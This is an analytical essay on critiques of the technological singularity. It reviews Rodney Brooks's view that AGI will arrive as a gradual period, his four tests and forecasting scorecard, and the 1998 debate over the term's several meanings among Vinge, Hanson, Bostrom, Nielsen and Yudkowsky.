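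His criticism therefore weakens the case for the predicted dates and for calling the singularity "inevitable". Kurzweil's forecast requires a curve to continue to 2045, and progress in brain science and medicine to keep pace with progress in chips. Nordmann was right that nobody had given a reason to expect this, and the record since 2008 supports him, because each field has moved at its own pace and faced its own obstacles. He was wrong about cancer and stroke, and too pessimistic about brain implants. He did not address the possibility that a machine, once good enough, would break the trend by itself.

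## Rodney Brooks: a period and not an event

Rodney Brooks believes that people will one day build machines as intelligent as themselves, but he disagrees with the singularity's enthusiasts about how it will happen. Brooks had run the computer science and AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In September 2007 he set out both views in "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event", his keynote at the enthusiasts' own conference, the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. About 1,000 people attended, according to one of the speakers, Omohundro (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007*. In June 2008 Brooks made the same case in *I, Rodney Brooks, Am a Robot*, an article for the IEEE Spectrum special report to which Nordmann also contributed.

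The article's premise is that people are machines, made of molecules that follow the rules of physics and chemistry. If researchers learn the rules that govern the brain, they could in principle reproduce them in silicon and steel, and Brooks expected the result to have emotions and consciousness as well as intelligence. This view is closer to Chalmers's than to Nordmann's.

Brooks's view of the future combines five claims. He expects machines to improve generation by generation, and the world to change a great deal before AGI arrives. He also expects people and machines to merge, which would leave no separate "us" for the machines to overtake, so the change might pass unnoticed. Finally, he thinks AGI is unlikely before 2030. Each claim needs its own argument, and some have held up much better than others since 2008.

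### The world before the machine

Brooks saw no reason to expect a single technological "big bang". He expected companies to start with the mildly intelligent systems they already had, then invent, perfect and sell better ones for ordinary economic and social reasons. According to Lamis (2007), in *Rodney Brooks Keynote at Singularity Summit*, he put the most stress on the ageing of rich countries, which would lead investors and governments to pay for robots to do the work of missing people. He also did not expect AGI to appear by accident. In Corwin's eyewitness account, *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007*, Brooks compares that to accidentally building a Boeing 747 in the back yard.

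Brooks illustrated the second claim with a balloon. In the extract from the talk in Culturemonkey's *Singularity Summit* (2008), he imagined two Parisians watching the first hot-air balloon in 1783. They might fear that it would crash and burn the city down, or hope to rise high enough to touch God's face. They would not think to look forward to crossing the world in a day, or to complain about airport noise. He thought films about the future make a similar mistake by adding one thing to the present world. In a scene from *Bicentennial Man*, a household owns a fully working android, yet its members still read a paper newspaper and pour their own orange juice. He argued that AGI, too, will arrive in a world different from today's.

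The example is a good reply to Vinge. Nobody in 1783 could have described air travel in 1983, but no year in between was a singularity. Two centuries of ordinary change can make the future as hard to predict as a sudden break can, so a prediction horizon is not evidence of a break.

But the example also raises two problems for Brooks. The inventors of the aeroplane worked from kites and gliders, not balloons, so someone who judged the prospects of flight in 1900 by the steady improvement of balloons would have been badly surprised. Brooks also told the audience that by the time AGI arrives "we" would be long gone, "but in a positive way". If the Parisians could not foresee airports, he can hardly know that the changes before AGI will be welcome.

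He meant that people would have become partly machine. *The Panasonic Professor* (goatchurch, 2007), a post on a science fiction blog, describes the scenarios he offered, which included brain implants developed from the cochlear implants that already help deaf people hear. Rants from the Rookery's *I think I saw this movie* (2007) copies a press report in which he says that "who is us and who is them" would become a different sort of question. He went further in the article, writing that people need not fear their machines because they will stay a step ahead by putting the same technology into their own heads and bodies.

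Brooks's claim that people will stay ahead of machines by merging with them has fared worst. The best speech implants let a few paralysed volunteers talk at a third or more of normal speed, and nobody has used one to give a healthy person the abilities of a language model. People who consult a chatbot on a phone have merged with a machine in a looser sense, but that does not keep them ahead of it.

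### Gradual, slow and harmless

Rodney Brooks describes the singularity as a period and not an event, which implies that change would come gradually, in small steps. Gradual change can still be fast or harmful.

Machines that improve by 10 per cent a generation, as in the earlier example, need 49 generations to reach superintelligence. If a company needs two years to design, build and sell each generation, the process takes 98 years. If the machines design their own successors in a week, the same 10 per cent improvements take less than a year.

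In Brooks's account, the period is long because people set its pace. Good argues that at some point people stop being the designers, and appealing to the usual economic forces does not answer him, since those forces would reward whoever shortened the cycle. Brooks gives a better answer in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), where he distinguishes the speed of new research ideas from the speeds of hype, of large-scale deployment and of change in the whole economy. He thinks people mistakenly assume that these speeds are all the same. A program might improve very fast while hospitals and building sites take decades to use what it can do. This is a good reason to expect slow effects in the physical world, though it doesn't limit how fast the program itself improves.

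Brooks knows that gradual change can be fast. In the same scorecard, the main surprise he lists since 2018 is the Falcon 9 rocket. SpaceX had launched it 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times eight years later, which he calculates as growth of 38 per cent a year. Each launch became unremarkable, but he had not foreseen the total. In *My IEEE Spectrum Columns and Articles*, he describes one of his columns as being about how autocatalysis, a process whose products speed up their own production, can change the human world quickly, within a single lifetime.

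Slow progress can also end in an abrupt change, since Vinge's argument about software implies that a longer delay makes the eventual break sharper. So Brooks's guess that AGI would not come before 2030 does not support his claim that the change will be a period and not an event. In the same special report, Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, thought that machines more intelligent than humans might arrive quickly but that no runaway growth would follow.

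As for harm, Brooks told the summit that he saw too much "techno salvation and techno holocaust" in the debate, and that in his experience things never turn out quite as well as people expect or as badly as they fear. That remark reflects a temperament more than an argument, but he gave an argument in his 2017 essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*. He wrote that superintelligent machines will not take anyone by surprise, because people will first have lived with many less capable ones. He also expected that machines would be merely annoying before any were malevolent, and that people would have learned to deal with the annoying ones by then.

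This works for dangers that show themselves early, before they do much damage, as faulty brakes do. It works less well when people can see the harm coming but profit from the actions that cause it, as with greenhouse gases. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could go wrong in this way. If companies and governments need people less and less, people could lose their influence over both without any machine seizing power. Brooks would presumably reply that people will keep up by merging with machines. His case that the change will be harmless therefore depends on implants improving as fast as machines, which they have not done so far.

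### Why call it a singularity?

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his work on digital contracts, asked in a 2011 blog post why anyone should call the singularity by that name if it is a period. The objection is sound in mathematics, because a hyperbola goes to infinity at a single point. Szabo also denied that unpredictability sets the singularity apart from other changes. Few people in the early 1950s foresaw life after the sexual revolution, and few in the 1440s could picture a society in which most people read, but both changes took years.

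Brooks had an excuse, since he was using his hosts' definition. According to goatchurch, he told the audience that he had looked up what the Singularity Institute meant by the word and found "the technological creation of a smarter than human intelligence". That definition doesn't require rapid change. Kurzweil, too, had defined the singularity in his 2005 book as "a future period" of extremely rapid change, so Szabo's question also applies to him. Yudkowsky, who spoke straight after Brooks, told the summit that the word covered three separate schools of thought. Still, Brooks could drop the word without changing his view, which is that AGI will arrive over decades in a world that is changing along with it.

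Vinge replied to Brooks in the closing article of the special report. He agreed with the suggestion that a singularity might happen without anyone noticing, but only if it came about because humanity, together with its networks and databases, effectively became a superhuman being. In that case there might be no explicit evidence of the change, and people could go on arguing about whether it had happened. He thought the change would be harder to deny if it came through the tiny processors embedded in everyday objects. In that scenario, which he called Digital Gaia, the physical world would begin to behave strangely.

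Vinge also answered the question of whether computers will ever be as smart as humans: "Yes, but only briefly." His central disagreement with Brooks is over how long that stage will last. Vinge expects machines to pass through it too quickly for anyone to get used to it, while Brooks expects people to spend a long time alongside machines of roughly human ability and to change along with them.

Elsewhere in the article, though, Vinge's picture of progress looks a lot like Brooks's. He borrows an image from Hanson, in which the tasks that only humans can do were once a continent, and rising water had reduced it to an archipelago by the end of the twentieth century. In this image, machines take over the remaining tasks one at a time, as each island goes under. How long the last tasks remain depends on how hard they are for machines, which neither Vinge nor Brooks could measure.

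Brooks also raised a more basic doubt, that some essential part of intelligence might not lend itself to computation, in which case researchers would need a new conceptual framework. Vinge conceded that this could prevent a singularity, but pointed out that the research he had in mind covers much more than formal computation.

### The four tests

Unlike most people who write about AGI, Brooks said what would count as progress towards it. In his view, a true AGI would need at least the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He thought building a machine with all four might take 10 years or 100.

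Of the abilities Brooks asked for, computers first came close to a two-year-old's object recognition. A child of that age can recognise a shoe of a kind she has never seen. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft entered a neural network in ImageNet, a contest in naming the main object in a photograph. Allowed five guesses, it was wrong 3.6 per cent of the time, against about 5 per cent for a person who had practised. Machine vision still has odd gaps. BabyVision, a paper from January 2026, tested models on picture puzzles that need almost no language. The best model scored about 50 per cent, while adults scored 94, and six-year-olds also did better than the model. Newer models may well have narrowed the gap, and the puzzles test more than object recognition, which is the only visual ability Brooks asked for.

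A four-year-old copes with unfinished sentences, idioms and other people's mistakes. Machines passed this test in writing some time ago. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had volunteers hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a program at once and then say which was which. In results from 2025, the volunteers took GPT-4.5, a language model instructed to play a character, for the human 73 per cent of the time. Such models learn from trillions of words, compared with tens of millions for a small child, but Brooks's test does not consider how a machine acquires the ability.

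Dexterity is much further behind. A six-year-old can tie shoelaces, pick up a playing card from a table and find a toy in a bag by feel. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind showed a pair of robot arms tying shoelaces, after training on thousands of demonstrations of people guiding the arms through the task. Brooks (2026) predicts that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. His reason, given in a 2025 essay, is that the human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while the companies that build humanoid robots train them largely on video, which does not record touch. The shoelace robot is a partial counterexample because it relied on cameras, but cameras would not help a robot find a toy inside a bag.

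Brooks has a stake in the debate over humanoid robots, because his present company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled robots for warehouses. But he argued for robots in human form at MIT in the 1990s, according to Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way*, which quotes his co-founder as saying that the current craze is "kind of his fault".

The last test is understanding what other people believe. A girl sees her mother put chocolate in a drawer and leave, and then sees her brother take it. By eight she knows that her mother still believes the chocolate is in the drawer. Michal Kosinski of Stanford gave language models written puzzles of this kind and reported in 2024 that GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, about as many as six-year-olds in earlier studies. But the writer of a story selects the facts that matter, whereas a child has to notice them in a room full of other things. In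 *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), which reprints his forecasts, Brooks still lists a robot that understands people as a six-year-old does under "not in my lifetime", by which he means not before 2050.

Because six is younger than eight, his tests and forecasts together rule out AGI before 2050, although he never puts it that way.

Whether this matters for the singularity depends on which abilities a sudden break requires. Good's ultraintelligent machine has to surpass people in every intellectual activity, which doesn't include physical skills like tying shoelaces. A program with no hands and a poor grasp of family life might still design better programs. Brooks chose tests to suit the robots he wanted to build, which would have to lift a frail person out of bed and understand why she was upset. Those tests are poor warning signs for an intelligence explosion. But the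 order of events so far fits his account fairly well. Machines mastered naming objects about a decade before they could pass for a person in conversation, and robot hands are still clumsy, so if AGI means all four abilities, it is arriving over a period.

### Brooks's own curves

Nordmann accused the singularity's advocates of extending curves without asking what drives them. Brooks extended a curve in the same way in his keynote. According to Lamis, he used Apple's iPod music player as an example of exponential growth and offered a formula in which the storage that $400 would buy started at 10 gigabytes in 2003 and doubled every year. By this formula, an iPod would hold the contents of the Library of Congress by 2013 and every film ever made by 2020.

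| Year | Formula, for $400 | Largest iPod on sale |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 160 GB | 160 GB, for $349 |
| 2013 | 10,240 GB | 160 GB, for $249 |
| 2020 | 1,310,720 GB | 256 GB, for $399 |

The formula fit very well in 2007, since Apple had announced the 160-gigabyte model three days before the talk. For 2020 it is too high by a factor of about 5,000. The iPod is a slightly unfair comparison, because Apple had switched from small hard disks to flash memory, which costs more per gigabyte. But even a bare desktop disk at about $400 held only about 16,000 gigabytes in 2020, so the formula is still too high by a factor of 80.

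Technical difficulty was only part of the reason. The curve had also depended on demand, which disappeared once people began to stream music and films over the internet and hardly anyone still wanted to carry every film ever made in a pocket. Brooks recognized this, and in the 2017 essay he used the iPod's storage as a warning against trusting exponential trends.

His other example was the self-driving vehicle. In the late 1970s a robot cart at Stanford crossed 20 metres in about six hours. In 2005 Stanley, a Stanford car, won a desert race of 212 kilometres in a little under seven. Brooks correctly calculated that the distance had doubled every two years, but distance covered in a fixed time is a measure of speed. If the trend had continued, a driverless car in 2025 would have covered about 217,000 kilometres in six hours, which is faster than a satellite in low orbit. By 2005 driverless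 cars were fast enough but lacked the ability to handle rare situations, which this curve did not measure.

Around the same time, in slides for the fortieth anniversary of LAAS, a French research laboratory, Brooks projected that the computing power a dollar buys would double every 1.88 years. So he accepted much the same hardware trend as Kurzweil, but he expected it to produce cheaper and more capable robots, while Kurzweil expected it to produce minds.

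He is warier now. His January 2026 scorecard discusses quantum computing, where exponential growth could still take centuries to reach a distant target. Quantum computers had factored a 4-bit number by 2001 and a 35-bit number by late 2024. That is 31 doublings in 23 years, which Brooks calls "quite exponential", but he adds that at this rate it could take another 500 years to reach the 1,024-bit numbers used in encryption. (A constant rate would give more than 700.)

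### Keeping score

Brooks has become more pessimistic about when AGI will arrive. In 2008 he would say only that it was unlikely before 2030. Some years later, in an IEEE Spectrum survey quoted by the blog Afflictor, he said human-level machines were well over a century away. In a 2018 essay he mocked people who announce that superintelligence is coming soon but have no idea how anyone would build it.

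On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review it every year until 2050. In January 2026 he judged that the predictions had "held up pretty well" but had been a little too optimistic overall. In July he settled seven more early, which left 19 open. He counted six of the seven as correct and admitted that he had been too optimistic in predicting that tourist flights to the edge of space would run more than once a week by 2026.

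Brooks's forecasting record is good, though the format of his predictions helps him. Only five of the fourteen entries in his table on robotics and AI include a date by which he expected something to happen. In most of the others, he predicts only that something will not happen before a certain year, so he is right if nothing happens by then. Such predictions were still risky in 2018, when several companies were promising driverless cars within a year or two.

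Brooks also grades his own predictions, and at least one of the grades looks generous. He predicted that the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models, which became famous in 2023, as a success, though he admits he had no idea what the next big thing would be. But language models are deep learning on a far larger scale. He got the date right but wrongly expected people to be looking for something other than deep learning by then.

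The other doubtful mark concerns taxis. Brooks predicted that no driverless service would operate in 50 large American cities before 2028. In July he agreed to count services like Waymo's, whose cars can call on remote staff for help, because they will not reach 50 cities in time. He also predicted that before 2032 no driverless taxi would pick up and drop off passengers wherever they liked, even in a limited part of one city. Waymo's customers in San Francisco would probably say this has already happened. Brooks leaves the prediction open, so he seems to apply the looser standard only where it does not make his prediction wrong.

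Brooks's reason for the stricter standard is still worth taking seriously. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* (2021), he observed that nearly every successful use of AI either has a person somewhere in the loop or is one where mistakes do little harm. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, for example, Waymo's cars met more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, and some sent requests for staff to confirm what to do. The staff could not keep up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Waymo's service is partly a new way of organising human labour, though it looks like a finished replacement for drivers. Brooks's "period" should contain many intermediate stages of this kind.

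His expectation that the world would adapt to the machines has been less accurate. In a 2018 interview, Econlib's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence*, he said that cities would start with special areas for driverless cars. By July 2026 he knew of no city that had considered the idea, except perhaps Singapore. The robots for old people, which in 2007 he expected to drive the whole process, have not arrived either. He now says that no robot can reliably do even one of the basic tasks, such as helping someone into bed or onto a toilet, and that he was "way too optimistic" about governments paying for the research.

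So physical machines have progressed even more slowly than Brooks expected, but software has progressed faster. His July 2018 essay *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today* listed seven things that AI could hardly do at all. Several of them, such as handling objects with real dexterity and bonding with people, are still hard. But the list also included writing or debugging a computer program, the item that matters most to Good's argument, and language models now do both routinely.

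## The objection that the word joins several separate claims

Nordmann criticized the trend lines used to support the singularity, but this criticism doesn't affect Good's argument, which doesn't use any. Brooks expected machines to become as intelligent as people and denied only that their arrival would be a single event. Both critics rejected "the singularity" but left much of it unchallenged, so they may have been rejecting different things. Several writers have concluded that the word covers separate claims, and some call the whole idea incoherent.

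Calling the singularity incoherent can mean that the idea contradicts itself, in which case no singularity could ever happen. It can also mean that the word is ambiguous, so that speakers switch between meanings without noticing, or merely that it is vague. Vagueness is the least harmful of the three, since historians write sensibly about the Renaissance without agreeing on the year it began.

### Thirteen replies to Vinge

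In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson explains that he organised a debate in 1998 because thousands of conversations about the singularity had ranged so widely that they rarely examined any one claim. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. Good, Szabo and the writer Kevin Kelly were invited but were not among the thirteen. Anyone could then join a two-week discussion on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology.

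The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained that different authors, and sometimes the same author at different times, meant different things by "singularity". *The Singularity is Nonsense*, a later critique by Tim Tyler, quotes Bostrom's list of meanings. "Verticality" is a point at which technology develops extremely fast. "Superintelligence" is the creation of superhuman AI. "Unpredictability" is a point beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Bostrom thought Vinge believed all three claims, but could not tell whether Vinge's definition included them all.

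Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who often wrote about such futures, divided the subject differently. In the "transcension", people turn themselves into something more than human and unknowable. The "prediction horizon" is Vinge's point beyond which we can't predict the future. The "inflexion point" is when progress is fastest and begins to slow. On the S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 in the earlier table, this happens at about t = 6.9, when the quantity reaches 500. Someone who uses the word in this last sense expects progress to slow after the singularity, while Good and Kurzweil expect it to keep speeding up.

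The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that Vinge's singularity requires three hypotheses to all be true. The first is that within a few decades, machines will dominate every area of life in which human superiority has mattered. The second is that if they do, people will be unable to predict anything beyond that point. The third is that new technology will make possible whatever physics allows, so trying to predict is useless. Nielsen found the first hypothesis highly questionable, since very intelligent beings may not want to rule. He noted that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that humans and bacteria both have a good claim to dominate the Earth.

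The three hypotheses on Nielsen's list can each seem likely and still be unlikely to all hold. If someone gives the first a 70 per cent chance, and gives each of the others 70 per cent assuming the ones before it hold, the chance of all three is only about 34 per cent.

In his replies, Vinge reduced his claim to two points. The first was that people could plausibly create superhuman intelligence if technical progress continued for a few more years. The second was that this intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He now described verticality as a plausible side effect. He also admitted that the greatest weakness of the word "singularity" is that it implies something becomes infinite, which he had never meant. He rather liked a suggestion to call the event "the transcendence".

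Hanson was disappointed and conceded with "O.K. Uncle" in the messages that Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) exchanged on the email list. He had assumed that Vinge had a specific concept, and now thought Vinge meant little more than that big changes would follow the arrival of superhumans. Vinge's opinions about dates and speed turned out to be separate from the concept. That same week, Vinge rated a very hard takeoff the most likely outcome. He thought the second most likely was no singularity at all, because programmers would fail to manage the complexity of their software.

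### Schools and strong claims

In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then called the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky described three schools of thought about the singularity and gave each a core claim and a strong claim.

The core claim of the "Accelerating Change" school is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim adds that progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict when new technologies will arrive. The core claim of the "Event Horizon" school is that minds better than human ones will make the future far stranger than most science fiction, and the strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable. The core claim of the "Intelligence Explosion" school is that smarter minds can make themselves smarter still. The strong claim is that each improvement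 leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, until the process produces superintelligence.

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. Anyone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman AI to predict the computers of 2099 contradicts the Event Horizon school, which considers that future unpredictable. The same prediction assumes that progress will keep its old pace, which the Intelligence Explosion school denies. The strong claims of those two schools also conflict with each other, though Yudkowsky did not spell this out. If nobody can predict anything about a world with superhuman minds, nobody can predict that those minds will go on improving themselves.

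| | Fast change | Superior minds | Failure of prediction | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | Verticality | Superintelligence | Unpredictability | |
| Sandberg, 1998 | | Transcension | Prediction horizon | Inflexion point |
| Nielsen, 1998 | | Dominant AI | Incomprehensibility | Whatever physics allows becomes possible |
| Yudkowsky, 2007 | Accelerating Change | Intelligence Explosion | Event Horizon | |

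By 2010 Sandberg had counted nine meanings in a survey of mathematical models of the singularity. One was a "complexity disaster", in which an increasingly interconnected world becomes unstable. Another was infinite progress, which he noted few people, if any, consider plausible. Many of the models he reviewed came from economics, and he concluded that even slightly increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. This is useful for the meanings that concern growth, but a growth model has no variable for whether people can understand events, so it can't show whether there will be a prediction horizon.

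### A singularity with a part missing

Suppose that in 2040 a company builds a machine that outperforms every human scientist. Within three years, the machine and its successors produce as much new technology as the whole twentieth century did. But forecasters had published a hundred predictions in 2039, and ninety of them come true. The predictions included that electricity use would triple, most office jobs would disappear, and the machine would keep pursuing the goals its makers had given it.

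In Bostrom's terms, this story has verticality and superintelligence but not unpredictability. A follower of Good would say there has been a singularity, because there has been an intelligence explosion. Vinge in 1993 would have had to say there hasn't, because events remained predictable. Vinge in 1998 might have said there has, provided people found the new science harder to follow than the old. They could disagree about this while agreeing on everything that happened in those three years, so no further discovery would settle their argument.

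Bostrom was right to call this a purely verbal question, but verbal questions matter when people make forecasts. Two people who had bet in 1998 on "a singularity by 2030" could watch the same events and both claim the money. Kurzweil avoided this problem in his $20,000 wager with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. They bet on whether a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029, and wrote down the rules for the test.

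Other combinations are possible. Bostrom thought that machines able to build things atom by atom would bring very fast progress, but no singularity without a superintelligence to design the products. Vinge agreed. Max More, another of the thirteen, expected superintelligence without verticality, which he called a "Surge".

### The wall and the fog

Unpredictability appears on all four lists in the table, and it is the claim Vinge's critics attacked most in 1998. Hanson thought the future gets gradually harder to predict the further ahead we look, as it always has, with no point beyond which we can predict nothing. He accepted that new kinds of mind might make prediction somewhat harder.

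Vinge had compared people trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because, unlike people, they cannot think abstractly at all. People also have sciences of the mind and can work in groups, which already manage systems too complex for any one member to grasp. Damien Sullivan, a programmer, added that anyone who can follow a rule step by step can in principle follow any reasoning, given enough time and data. But this does not help a forecaster if the calculation would take a million years by hand.

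Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He still intuitively favoured the wall, but had come to find a tamer picture more plausible, in which the decision-making part of a superhuman mind is not much deeper than a person. In *Singularity* (1998), a message to the email list, Hanson wrote that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" wasn't meant literally, though Vinge "for some reason" still liked the word.

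Hal Finney, a programmer, took the comparison with animals more literally. Insects don't understand people, but their instincts contain a crude model of the world that works fairly well for dealing with them. Butterflies avoid anything large that approaches, and lice and cockroaches thrive around people. By analogy, people might be able to predict the few things they most need to know about superhuman minds. But Finney's examples are all animals that survived contact with people. The dodo's instincts gave it no protection when sailors arrived, and it went extinct.

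Nielsen pointed out that a prediction only has to give some futures a higher probability than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, the evidence made it very probable, though not certain, that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole. Physics alone lets us make predictions of this kind about a superintelligence. If relativity is right, even a superintelligence could not send a signal faster than light. It also could not copy an unknown quantum state. Physicists proved this second limit only in 1982, from facts they had known since the 1920s, so there may be many more such limits to find.

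Yudkowsky's account of the Event Horizon school uses the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play as well as it did. But someone who barely knew the rules could have predicted that it would beat a club player. Similarly, people may be unable to foresee what a superintelligence will do and still foresee that it will achieve its goals. This prediction is useful only if they know what those goals are. Bostrom thought they could know them, because people would build the first superintelligence and could choose its values, unless they made a serious mistake.

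Bostrom also argued that total unpredictability would leave people no reason to try to influence the outcome. If people can't know anything about the world after the singularity, they can't know that one way of building the machine is better than another. A defender replies in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* that we can expect profound changes without knowing what they will be, so uncertainty doesn't justify delay. This shows why the subject deserves attention, but it doesn't answer Bostrom, because people need some reason to expect different results from two actions to choose between them, and high stakes don't provide one. Vinge seems to have agreed in practice, since he told Hanson that if the takeoff is soft, speculating about superhumans is "a matter of life and death".

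The extreme version of the claim is wrong, and Vinge did not insist on it. Szabo objected in his 2011 post that the mild version, that the future will be harder to predict, fits far too many things. By this standard the stock market is "an ongoing, rolling singularity", and so is most of the weather. A reader answered that people can predict a good deal about both, since share prices tend to rise over decades and climate scientists disagree about only a few degrees of warming. Szabo replied that the great surprises of the past came without warning, so nobody knew when the old expectations would fail.

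Tyler adds a second objection in *Against The Singularity*, that different things become unpredictable on different timescales. Astronomers can date an eclipse centuries ahead, but nobody can say that far ahead whether it will rain that day. Tyler also thinks that each horizon of prediction recedes as people approach it, so nobody ever reaches it.

A limit on foresight that moves forward with time describes ordinary ignorance, but Vinge's wall, the point beyond which forecasts fail, is supposed to stay in place. If forecasters can always see about twenty years ahead, they could see to 2013 in 1993 and can see to 2046 in 2026. If a wall stands at 2030, they could see 37 years ahead in 1993 but only four in 2026. Only a fixed wall would be new, and Vinge's is fixed because he tied it to an event, the first superhuman mind. Unpredictability is therefore not evidence that the event is coming.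 Anyone defending the claim has to show on other grounds that people will build such a mind, and then argue that forecasts will fail when they do.

### Borrowed physics

Much of the confusion comes from comparisons with black holes. In *What is a singularity?* (2014), on her blog Backreaction, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder reviewed the popular explanations of the technological singularity and found that they mix up several things.

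In mathematics, a singularity is usually a point where a function or its slope goes to infinity. In Einstein's theory of gravity, a black hole contains a singularity where the curvature of space and time becomes infinite and the path of anything that falls in ends. The event horizon, much further out, is a boundary that nothing inside can escape, not even light. Nothing becomes infinite there, and a traveller would notice nothing special while crossing it. People outside cannot see past the horizon, but the theory still predicts what happens behind it. The theory breaks down only at the singularity, where its equations give no sensible answer.

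Writers on technology have borrowed from all of these. In his introduction to the 2008 magazine report, Zorpette wrote that the technological explosion will "suck us beyond the event horizon". Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, also chose the event horizon and denied that he had ever meant a point of infinity. He thought people could still use their intelligence to infer what lies beyond the horizon. Vinge used a different metaphor, the breakdown of a theory. He told Broderick that he had in mind a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed.

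Hossenfelder suspects that von Neumann meant a failure of prediction too, because an "essential singularity" can behave very oddly. Her example is the function e^(−1/x) near x = 0. Someone who approaches zero from the positive side sees it shrink to 0.135 at x = 0.5 and to 0.00005 at x = 0.1. It gets ever flatter, and nothing suggests that anything is about to happen. But just across zero, at x = −0.1, the value is about 22,000. Here prediction fails completely without any acceleration beforehand, so even in mathematics Bostrom's verticality and unpredictability can come apart. (Ulam's sentence, however, is about human affairs that could not continue, which is not quite the same as affairs that nobody could predict.)

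The astrophysicist Piet Hut objects to the idea of an infinity, arguing in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality* (2017) that any theory that predicts one is wrong. For example, in an early model of the atom, electrons circled the nucleus like planets around the sun. Calculations showed that they would radiate away their energy and, in far less than a second, crash into the nucleus, where the attraction would be infinite. Physicists concluded that the model was wrong, not that atoms were singularities, and over a few decades they replaced it with quantum theory.

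Hut is right about infinities, but he aims his argument at people who extend exponential trends, and an exponential never reaches infinity. His principle does count against the hyperbolic "speed explosion", though Chalmers had already conceded that point.

Removing the infinity from a model also does not show what would happen instead. In the atom, the predicted collapse disappeared along with the infinity, and electrons turned out to be stable. Most physicists expect a better theory to remove the singularity from black holes too, but as Hossenfelder says, a black hole without its singularity is still a black hole. If a model of technology runs to infinity in 2045, the actual outcome might be a gentle levelling-off, or a change so large that people who lived through it would hardly care that it was finite.

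Tyler also concludes from the physics that a broken model is a problem with the model, not an event in the future. That is true of the atom, because electrons never behaved as the old model said. But a model of society can also fail because society has changed. "Every invention comes from a human brain" might be true for thousands of years and then become false on a certain date. The comparison with physics obscures this, because Vinge was predicting that the world would change, not just that a theory was mistaken.

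### Limits

Jeff Hawkins made a related objection in the 2008 magazine report. He wrote that a computer able to design faster computers would speed up progress for a while, but there are limits to how fast any computer can run, so engineers would end up in the same place a little sooner. Exponential growth uses up resources exponentially, and he saw no reason why intelligent machines should be an exception. The Stanford University student project *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010) discusses his objection together with that of Gordon Moore, who also doubted the singularity even though its advocates rely heavily on Moore's law.

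Hawkins described the singularity as growth towards intelligence that is infinite, or at least extremely large. His argument rules out infinite intelligence, but it rules out extremely large intelligence only if the limits are close. Szabo argued that the ultimate limit is the supply of matter. Nobody can travel faster than light, so the matter within reach lies inside a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time. Exponential growth would eventually overtake that supply and have to end, but this could take a very long time. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second, which is about 115 doublings above the 10 quadrillion that Horgan gave for the brain. Nobody knows how to get anywhere near that limit, and the practical limits may be much lower, but the laws of physics alone do not rule out an enormous increase.

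Hawkins rejected the singularity, but he expected machines more intelligent than people and so accepted the first of the two points to which Vinge had reduced the idea in 1998.

### Always near

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, argued in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium) that the singularity is an illusion of perspective. From any point on an exponential curve, the past looks long and flat, the present looks steep, and the curve seems about to go vertical. If something doubles every year, the last ten years of any chart contain 99.9 per cent of the growth, whether the chart ends in 1800 or 2000.

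Kelly also criticised a Kurzweil chart in which major events, from the origin of life to the computer, arrive at ever shorter intervals. Both axes are logarithmic, and one measures time before the present. The blogger Kevin Drum had extended the line to the present day, where it suggested the singularity was already happening. Kelly thought Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and reached the same conclusion about his own time.

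Kurzweil was right to call Drum's extension invalid. On such an axis, the step from a thousand years ago to a hundred is as long as the step from a hundred to ten, so the line can go on forever without reaching today. Kelly's point that Franklin's chart would look the same in 1800 holds only if Franklin had chosen his events as people tend to, with more of them closer to his own day. If events really followed a hyperbola towards a fixed date, that date would be the same no matter who drew the chart.

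Kurzweil conceded, though, that exponential curves look the same everywhere and that "the singularity is not a discrete event". But he argued that a smooth curve can still cross an important level. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three yearly doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, three more doublings at the same rate took the network from 10 million nodes to 80 million and changed the lives of the public.

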